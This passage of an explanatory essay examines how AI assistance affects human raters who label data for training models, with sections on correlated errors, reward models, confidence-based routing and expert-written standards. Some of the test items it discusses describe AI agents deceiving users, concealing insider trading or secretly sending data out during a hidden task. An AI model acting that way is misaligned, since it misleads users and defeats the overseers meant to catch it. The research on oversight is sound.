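The help made little difference to overall accuracy, but groups that saw Sonnet's candidate answers corrected fewer of its mistakes. Of the about 1,370 items Sonnet got wrong, these groups answered about 280 correctly, compared with about 500 for groups without help. They also answered about 190 more of the items Sonnet got right correctly, which nearly offset the loss of 220. Groups given Gemini's subtasks gained about 290 correct answers and lost about 210.

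The averages combine very different results for different types of question. Both forms of help added more than 30 percentage points on questions about when law or medicine treats groups of people differently. Groups without help got 38% of these test items right and Sonnet got 84.5%, so raters could learn much from the assistant with few correct answers to lose. On factual questions that require a web search, however, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

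### Why raters missed the right answer

The candidate answers were meant to help raters notice when Sonnet's top answer was wrong, but raters seldom did. When the top answer was wrong and the right one was also on the list, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on the items comparing two replies. Both kinds of item have only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

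Raters could probably tell from the reasons which answer Sonnet preferred, even though the order was shuffled and its confidence was hidden. In one conversation, a user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and it chose "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI said it had no information about it. The reference answer is that this was deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed.

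Sonnet gave "not deceptive" a probability of 95%. Its reason for that answer was that the AI "correctly states" that it lacks the information, and its reason for the other was that "one could argue" the earlier reply implied a male user. Two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive". They never saw the 95%, but the wording of the reasons made it fairly clear which answer Sonnet had rated more likely. Shi and colleagues picked this example from the items on which help had the largest effects, so it shows how a rater can go wrong but not how often.

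Some raters followed the model without being convinced. In another item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips, then told its manager about the tips but claimed it had not acted on them directly. The reference answer is "not deceptive", because the message disclosed the tips. Three raters without help chose that answer, with 75%, 75% and 50% confidence. Three raters with candidate answers all chose "deceptive", with 50%, 25% and 50% confidence. Warning such raters that the model may be wrong might not help much, since they already seemed to doubt it.

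Subtasks were meant to leave raters the parts on which the model had low confidence. On the culture items, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. In one comparison of two replies, raters had subtasks on which reply offered more empathetic validation and which was better overall, and Gemini had already answered "Option B" to both. All three assisted raters chose B, while all three unassisted raters chose A, the reference answer. The subtasks gave raters several chances to agree with Gemini but little new information.

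### How much the comparison can show

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. They recruited the groups in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so differences between the people could explain part of the drop. Some groups were also small, and all the unassisted judgments on the 640 robot items came from just 11 people. Each form of help came from a different model, so the study can't show whether candidate answers or subtasks are safer in general.

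The assistants also had no web search, while the same models could search when they answered the factual and cultural questions on their own. This may explain much of the 26-point drop on the factual questions. It also means the table sorts items by answers the raters didn't necessarily see. An assistant could give bad advice on an item the same model got right with search. This probably blurs the contrast between the two columns, so raters may have followed the advice they saw even more closely than the table suggests.

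Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the reference answers. For one long transcript, assisted raters accepted the model's verdict that an AI agent was behaving suspiciously, which disagreed with the reference answer. When the researchers read the transcript, they confirmed the model's claim that the agent had sent data out. The reference answer seems to have recorded whether the agent completed its hidden task, not whether it behaved suspiciously.

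These problems make the exact size of the drop uncertain, but I wouldn't dismiss it. It is large for both forms of help, and it matches the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, where raters also did much worse on the assistant's errors when they saw reasoning and verdicts, but not when they saw only evidence.

### When raters have little to lose

Xu and colleagues used a similar method and got a milder result. They showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on items where the model had low confidence. Of the 122 test items, the model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

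| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |

The gain of 17.4 points where the model was right is statistically significant, but the gain of 5.3 points where it was wrong is not. The data for the second are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about 13. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between the two gains as over-reliance. Their figures don't show over-reliance under the narrower definition, which requires that help lead raters to a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right, because raters did no worse on the model's errors than they had without help.

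Raters without help got fewer than one in five of these items right, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could change to wrong ones. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters without help got more than a third right. The second suggestion may also have led some raters to the correct answer when the model's main answer was wrong, although raters tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second.

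Raters adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But rejecting bad advice didn't help them much. When the model was wrong, raters who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected it. On a question with many possible answers, a rater can correctly distrust the model without knowing the right answer.

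The comparison may also understate the effect of advice, because Xu and colleagues allowed all their raters to use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Some of the raters counted as unassisted may therefore have had help from a chatbot.

### Why shared errors are worse than scattered ones

Developers often collect several labels for each item and use the majority answer. Suppose three raters each err 30% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong when two or all three of them err:

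3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

If nine raters are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 9.9% of the time. But if they all copy one assistant that is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is also wrong 30% of the time, and hiring more raters who copy it doesn't lower that rate.

Real raters fall in between. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice on 20% of the items, and 80% of raters follow that advice. On the other items, raters err 17.5% of the time, independently of each other. The average rater still errs 30% of the time, but extra raters help much less.

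| Number of raters | Unrelated mistakes | Bad advice on 20% of items | Everyone copies the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 24.4% | 30% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 20.5% | 30% |
| Very many | 0% | 20% | 30% |

(Share of majority answers that are wrong, in an invented example.)

In the middle column, voting removes nearly all of the raters' own mistakes but leaves nearly all of the assistant's. Voting also hides the assistant's mistakes from a developer who uses disagreement between raters to find items that need an expert, because with nine raters, most of those misled by the assistant would agree with each other.

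AI help doesn't always push raters towards the same mistake. In one item from Shi and colleagues, raters had to identify a Danish film director from clues about birth years. Gemini's own answer was right, but its subtasks started each of three raters from a different fact, and each named a different wrong director. Their disagreement would at least alert a developer to a problem.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to measure how much shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. With k voters whose errors have an average correlation of c,

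effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

A correlation of 0 means the raters' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they err on exactly the same items. If help raised the correlation between three raters' errors from 0.2 to 0.6, their votes would be worth about 1.4 independent votes instead of 2.1. These correlations are hypothetical, because neither Shi and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report how much help increased the overlap between raters' errors. A developer could measure this increase by giving the same items to groups with and without help.

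### What a reward model learns from shared errors

Random mistakes in labels weaken a reward model's preference for right answers, but mistakes that raters share can make it prefer wrong ones. If a reward model learns from pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and raters choose the wrong answer 30% of the time at random, it will still score right answers higher, by about 0.85. Training will then push the language model toward right answers, though less strongly than with perfect labels.

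Now suppose that raters make the same number of mistakes, but all on questions about one legal rule that the assistant misunderstands. These questions make up a third of the total, and raters choose the wrong answer on 90% of them, so their overall error rate is still 30%. But on this rule, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher than the right one by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. More labels from the same assisted raters will reinforce this error.

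Training a language model on these scores rewards it for repeating the mistake. If the developer then uses that model as the next assistant, it may recommend the mistake to raters more strongly, and their labels would reinforce it again. Shi and colleagues warn that feedback reviewed by people could still reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour if help makes people reproduce the model's errors. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues trained a model on their raters' labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

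Training could also make the remaining errors harder to catch, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2024. The later audit found faults in their training set-up but didn't repeat the test with people, so the size of this effect in normal training remains unclear.

The people in the 2024 test worked without an assistant. An assistant should remove the errors that it points out and the rater accepts as real. Training would then favour the errors that both the assistant and the rater miss. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the model's errors the assistant shares. If the assistant is a copy of the model being trained, it may share most of them.

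### Would another developer's model make different mistakes?

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so using a different developer's model as the assistant is a limited precaution. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between either model's errors and those of unassisted raters.

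The accuracies in the table at the start of this section imply that the correlation between the raters' errors and the model's rose from about 0.4 without help to about 0.62 with candidate answers and 0.68 with subtasks. Raters with help shared about as many of the model's mistakes as a rival company's model did, so a developer who pays people for an independent check could be getting something closer to a second AI opinion.

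Kohli found similar overlap in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more such models would never raise that number above about 2.6.

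All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their votes had been independent. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, the task closest to preference labelling, the panel's votes were also worth only about two independent votes.

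Choosing a critic from a different model family helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Suppose an assistant and its critic each get 20% of items wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the critic would also fail on 20% of the assistant's errors. That share would rise to about 47% with a correlation of 0.34, about 62% with 0.53, and about 68% with the 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

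Superficial changes to AI judges seem to do less to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that varying the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate these errors. Its ten judges together provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones.

A model may also be lenient towards mistakes that resemble its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to judge answers from 39 models without seeing the reference answers. To measure similarity, they compared how often two models agreed with how often they would agree by chance:

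similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This correction matters because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items. If they did so on 91%, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave to each option.

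Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, but Shi and colleagues found that newer ones still shared many errors.

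These studies measure how models answer or score items, which isn't quite the same as how they criticize them. A model that gives a wrong answer itself may still notice the flaw in another model's reasoning, just as CriticGPT sometimes found bugs that a model trained only to detect tampering had missed. None of the studies tested whether raters catch more errors with a critic from another developer. It would be sensible to use one anyway, but coming from a different company is weak evidence that a critic is independent. The developer training the model should therefore first check the critic on items with known answers, and choose it for the errors it catches in that particular model.

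### Does expertise protect raters?

People can follow bad advice even on tasks they do well without help. Shi and colleagues asked raters to judge detailed plans for a household robot, some of which were unsafe. The task required only everyday knowledge. Groups of raters rejected 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with subtasks. Help also led raters to correctly approve more of the safe plans.

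Trained people can also be misled by an assistant. In the skin-cancer experiment by Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, altered AI outputs misled doctors at every level of experience. The experienced developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues searched less widely once they had an automated review. Bad advice can also lower an expert's accuracy more than a non-expert's, because the expert would have been right more often without it.

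In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) report a more encouraging result. They asked 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first gave their own scores from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, recorded how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers told them to "verify, don't copy". The experts didn't know that the researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower.

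Across the 26 valid planted errors, the experts disagreed with the planted score 44% of the time, compared with 10% when the AI's score was about right. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of scores that were four points off. They also caught unjustified praise somewhat more often than unjustified criticism (51% vs. 40%).

The experts failed to flag more than half of the planted errors, but they seldom adopted them. They changed only 21% of their 312 scores on these items, and only 17% of those changes (about 11 scores) moved towards the planted score. But they also changed few scores when the AI was right, so they benefited less from good advice. On the items without planted errors, their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This improvement may be exaggerated, because the person who set those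 references had seen the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' own unassisted ratings.

It isn't clear that the experts kept their original scores because of their expertise. They had already committed to a score, knew they were checking an assistant that could be wrong, and had to say whether they agreed with each of its scores. Non-experts might have done the same under these conditions, but Dong and colleagues had no non-expert group. A better test would give the same wrong advice to experts and non-experts, and compare each group with similar people who saw no advice.

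The researchers also left out planted errors that people could recognize only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fair to the participants, but it removed the errors for which subject expertise should matter most. One mistake that was already in a video suggests how participants might have handled such errors. The video, on biology, placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI caught the mistake. If the AI had made it instead, teaching experience would probably not have been enough to correct it.

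## What can people still add to the model, and where is expertise still needed?

A developer who already has a model's answers gains from adding a rater only if the rater corrects more of them than they spoil. If p is the model's accuracy, q1 the rater's accuracy where the model is right and q0 the rater's accuracy where the model is wrong, the rater's labels beat the model's when

(1 − p)·q0 > p·(1 − q1)

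The left side is the share of all items on which the rater corrects the model, and the right side is the share on which the rater replaces the model's correct answer with a wrong one.

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 items right. A rater who corrects all 50 errors improves on the model only if they change fewer than 50 right answers to wrong ones, so they must keep more than 94.7% of the right answers. A rater who corrects half of the errors must keep more than 97.4%.

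| Model's accuracy | Rater catches every error | Rater catches half | Rater catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| 80% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| 95% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

(Share of the model's right answers that the rater must keep to break even.)

Solving the condition for p shows that a rater helps only when the model's accuracy is below q0 / (q0 + 1 − q1). In the study by Shi and colleagues, this limit is about 61% for the unassisted groups, 56% for groups that saw Sonnet's candidate answers, and 67% for groups that worked through Gemini's subtasks. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, so neither the unassisted groups nor those that saw its answers improved on it. The groups that worked through Gemini's subtasks were right 64.5% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini, at 63.4%. But if the raters' q0 and q1 stayed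 the same, a model that was right 80% of the time would be more accurate than all three.

### Teams and the better of their members

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The team scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI when the AI was better alone, but 0.46 above the person when the person was better alone.

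Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, assistance adds most to raters who already know a good deal, which weakens the case for using it to replace knowledge.

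In more than 95% of the systems covered by an earlier, smaller review, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. *AutoAnalysis*, a newer and larger review, found that teams did better, relative to whichever of them did better alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. *AutoAnalysis* calls this analysis exploratory because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

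### Sending people only some of the items

Routing is a simple way to divide the work. The usual rule keeps the model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and asks people about the rest. The model should be less accurate on the items it is unsure of, so people have an easier standard to beat there. The gain in overall accuracy is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

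In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 62%, which sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. The model was right on 60.5% of these, and the majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%. Sending these sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When raters saw search results and quoted evidence, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the same sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

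The evidence may account for only part of those last two points, because some of these raters had practised in earlier rounds. When the same sentences later went to practised raters without help, overall accuracy reached 90.3%, even with fewer ratings per sentence. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to exaggerate the gain, although a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the model alone.

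Routing helped much less in the study by Xu and colleagues. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9%, and the best routing rule scored 69.3%, a difference of about four questions. The study had almost no chance of distinguishing an effect that small from zero. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have added only about nine points.

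Shi and colleagues' study had more room for improvement. Their unassisted groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of rescaling the confidence, and pairing of people with a model. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which a developer could not know beforehand, yet accuracy still averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. This comparison is demanding because a developer may not know in advance whether people or the model will do better on a new type of question, but routing still left nearly all of the possible gain unrealized.

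AI assistance can also reduce the potential gain from routing. Groups that saw Sonnet's candidate answers corrected it on only about 7% of items, so a perfect router using their answers would have scored about 72% instead of 78%.

### Why confidence misses the errors

A router works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Researchers measure this by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 50%. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's stated confidence scored 73% and Gemini's 68%. Agreement among the human raters, the equivalent signal for people, scored 64%. On the deception questions used by Xu and colleagues, every measure of the model's confidence scored about 50%, so confidence did not help identify wrong answers.

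Making a model's confidence more realistic doesn't necessarily help a router choose between items. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the router can't use identical scores to tell the items apart. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling confidence scores brought them closer to the models' actual accuracy but didn't necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

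Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and 20 of those errors are among the 100 answers it is least sure of. The model is right on 80% of those 100, so people who review them must score above 80% to improve on it. Nobody reviews the other 30 errors, which would include Sonnet's mistake about the eating-disorder conversation, because it made that mistake with 95% confidence.

Questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. On the 122 low-confidence test questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, the model was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people 28.4%. Sending those questions to people would have lowered accuracy, even though the model's low confidence correctly marked them as hard for it. Sending hard items to people suited fact-checking because people were still fairly accurate on the sentences that were hard for the model.

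Assistance can also distort the choice between a rater's answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues found that people who worked through Gemini's subtasks reported higher confidence, so a rule that compared their confidence with the model's chose their answers more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than with unassisted raters, though this difference could be due to chance. The rule already kept the model's answer on 60 to 70% of items, which removed most of the benefit of assistance on items the model got right, but much of the harm from candidate answers remained on items it got wrong.

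### What people know that the model doesn't

A developer could instead send each question to people or to the model, depending on the kind of question. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at noticing manipulation in conversations and the warning signs of everyday fraud. People also did well on factual questions that a single web search could answer. The model was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work.

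Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether to answer it or send it to a person. Compared with the model alone, this approach scored about five points higher on one set of deception questions but about seven points lower on questions about different cultures. Across all eight datasets, it scored about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer would therefore need to test such rules on each new type of question, which requires items with known answers.

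Even so, people may offer more than a second model. On test items, perfect routing between people and either Sonnet or Gemini would have scored 78 to 79%, compared with 74.9% for perfect routing between the two models. However, it is hard to identify the items on which people are right.

Jain and colleagues also expect people to remain necessary because they are by definition the authority on human preferences. But each user is an authority only on their own preferences. When Shi and colleagues asked raters which of two replies another person had preferred, the majority answer was right on only 46% of the 412 test items, no better than a coin flip. The raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation, which may explain much of this result. Still, a developer who wants to know what users prefer would do better to ask them than to hire more raters or domain experts.

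### Experts who write the standards

Experts can contribute without labelling every item. Los Angeles court staff helped define the requirements for the debt cases, and the law students then applied the resulting checklist. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in which an AI judge applies the experts' standards.

Senior experts first review examples of AI output and explain their reasoning in interviews, which a small team turns into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of examples, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team rewrites it. Engineers then adjust the AI judge to match the experts' labels as closely as possible.

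In the first test, the judge sorted each source cited in AI answers about the news into one of six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and flagged outlets under state control. Under the standards, these include RT, the Russian state broadcaster, but not the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent.

Goldfarb and colleagues compared this judge with two others that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex built from a short task description. The agents saw example answers and citations but not the experts' standards or labels. The researchers used Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement, to measure how well each judge agreed with the experts about which sources were bad. Goel and colleagues used the same basic formula to measure similarity between models.

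A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose the experts and a judge each call 30% of sources bad. They would agree on 58% of sources by chance (0.3² + 0.7²), so a judge that agreed with the experts on 59% would be barely better than chance.

| Judge | κ with experts | 95% interval | Agreement if both call 30% of sources bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with expert guidance | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 91% |
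| Codex without it | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.42 | 71% |
| Claude Code without it | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.14 | 59% |

(The last column is an invented illustration.)

The gap is large, but Goldfarb and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. The experts' definition of a bad source included commercial content, informal sources, state-controlled outlets and sources writing outside their main area of competence. The other two judges never saw that definition, so they lost points even where their own was reasonable. A fairer test would give every judge the written standards but give only some judges the experts' labelled examples. It would also include standards written by non-experts, to show how much the expertise contributed. Most of the authors work at Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, so an independent replication would be particularly useful.

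The expert-guided judge also did less well at scoring an answer's overall sourcing. Its correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.37, though the other judges' were lower still, at 0.14 and 0.16. Deciding whether an outlet is state-controlled is also very different from deciding whether a patient needs an operation. The researchers hadn't yet validated a judge of factual accuracy, which they consider harder because the judge must first extract the claims and then verify them.

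The method uses far fewer expert labels than ordinary rating. The source test used about 230 labelled items to adjust the judge and 150 to check it. But the company also spent several hundred hours interviewing experts in different fields, and each new field needs its own experts and standards. That effort makes sense only if the judge will evaluate a large number of answers.

### Who developers hire, and what it costs

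Developers were already paying for expertise before these studies. Fortune (2024) reported that companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists with PhDs to label data, or paying firms such as Scale AI to do it, and that this was driving up costs.

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI publicly shifted from generalists to specialists. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) cites a Business Insider report that xAI had dismissed at least 500 people who helped train its chatbot, Grok. Staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts, according to The Decoder. The company said it would immediately increase its specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including medicine and finance. It advertised pay of $45 to $100 an hour for its tutors, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

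That plan may not have lasted. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported in June that xAI had paused hiring for the specialist team, though this single report has not been clearly confirmed. In any case, hiring decisions are weak evidence about accuracy. They suggest that xAI expected specialists to be worth the money, but not that it had compared them with assisted generalists.

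Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that even a developer who trained models entirely on AI ratings might need people to help train the AI raters and test how well they rate, as people already do. This would shift people from producing most of the labels to checking the system that produces them.

Non-experts also cost more than their hourly pay suggests, because developers usually need several of them per item. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for an estimated hour of work. Three raters at that rate cost $45 an hour, the same as one xAI tutor at the bottom of the advertised range. At that price, a specialist who works as fast as each of them and is more accurate than their majority vote is the better buy. At $100 an hour, the specialist would have to work more than twice as fast to cost the same per item.

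In the fact-checking study, each of the 280 sentences received five or six ratings. At about 15 ratings an hour, that is roughly 100 hours of work. The work produced about 69 more correct labels than the model alone, or one for every hour and a half. At $15 an hour, each additional correct label would cost about $22, before recruitment and software. That cost would rise quickly with a better model, because raters would have to review more correct answers for each error they found.

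### Could developers do without expert labels?

There is a reasonable case that non-experts with AI assistance could replace experts, at least for much of the work. Non-experts can judge evidence they understand, and checklists let them apply an expert's knowledge many times. The best models now outscore the experts who validated GPQA Diamond, so an expert's label on such a question might be less reliable than the model's answer. Experts also make mistakes. The court that handled the debt cases approved six requests it should have rejected.

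It is hard to tell when this arrangement has failed. Suppose assisted raters overrule a model on 40 of 1,000 two-choice questions. Their labels could be anywhere from four points more accurate than the model's, if they are right every time, to four points less accurate, if they are wrong every time. An expert could find out which by checking those 40 items. But that check would not cover the 960 items on which the raters and the model agreed, which include any of the model's mistakes that the raters accepted.

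To find those mistakes, an expert has to check a random sample of the answers on which everyone agrees. If 5% of those answers are wrong, checking 400 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. A sample of that size is affordable even at specialist rates, but it may miss an error confined to one narrow subject. A misunderstood drug interaction that affects one answer in 200 will appear about twice in the sample, and the expert could easily mistake the two cases for unrelated errors. A developer who knows which subjects are dangerous can sample more heavily from them, but choosing those subjects also requires expertise in the field.

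A developer can detect failure without an expert by running a program, comparing a quotation with its source, or waiting to see what happens to a patient. Another way is to plant errors and count how many the raters catch, as McAleese and colleagues did with code. In fields such as law and surgery, though, planting a realistic error takes the same knowledge as recognizing one.

Xu and colleagues tested only non-experts and say that results with domain experts could be very different, particularly on questions like those in GPQA. Experts might correct errors that the non-experts in these routing studies missed, which would make routing more useful. But Jain and colleagues expect reference answers from experts to become harder to collect as models improve. If experts can no longer tell whether their own rating or the model's is better when the two disagree, developers will need another way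 to check both.
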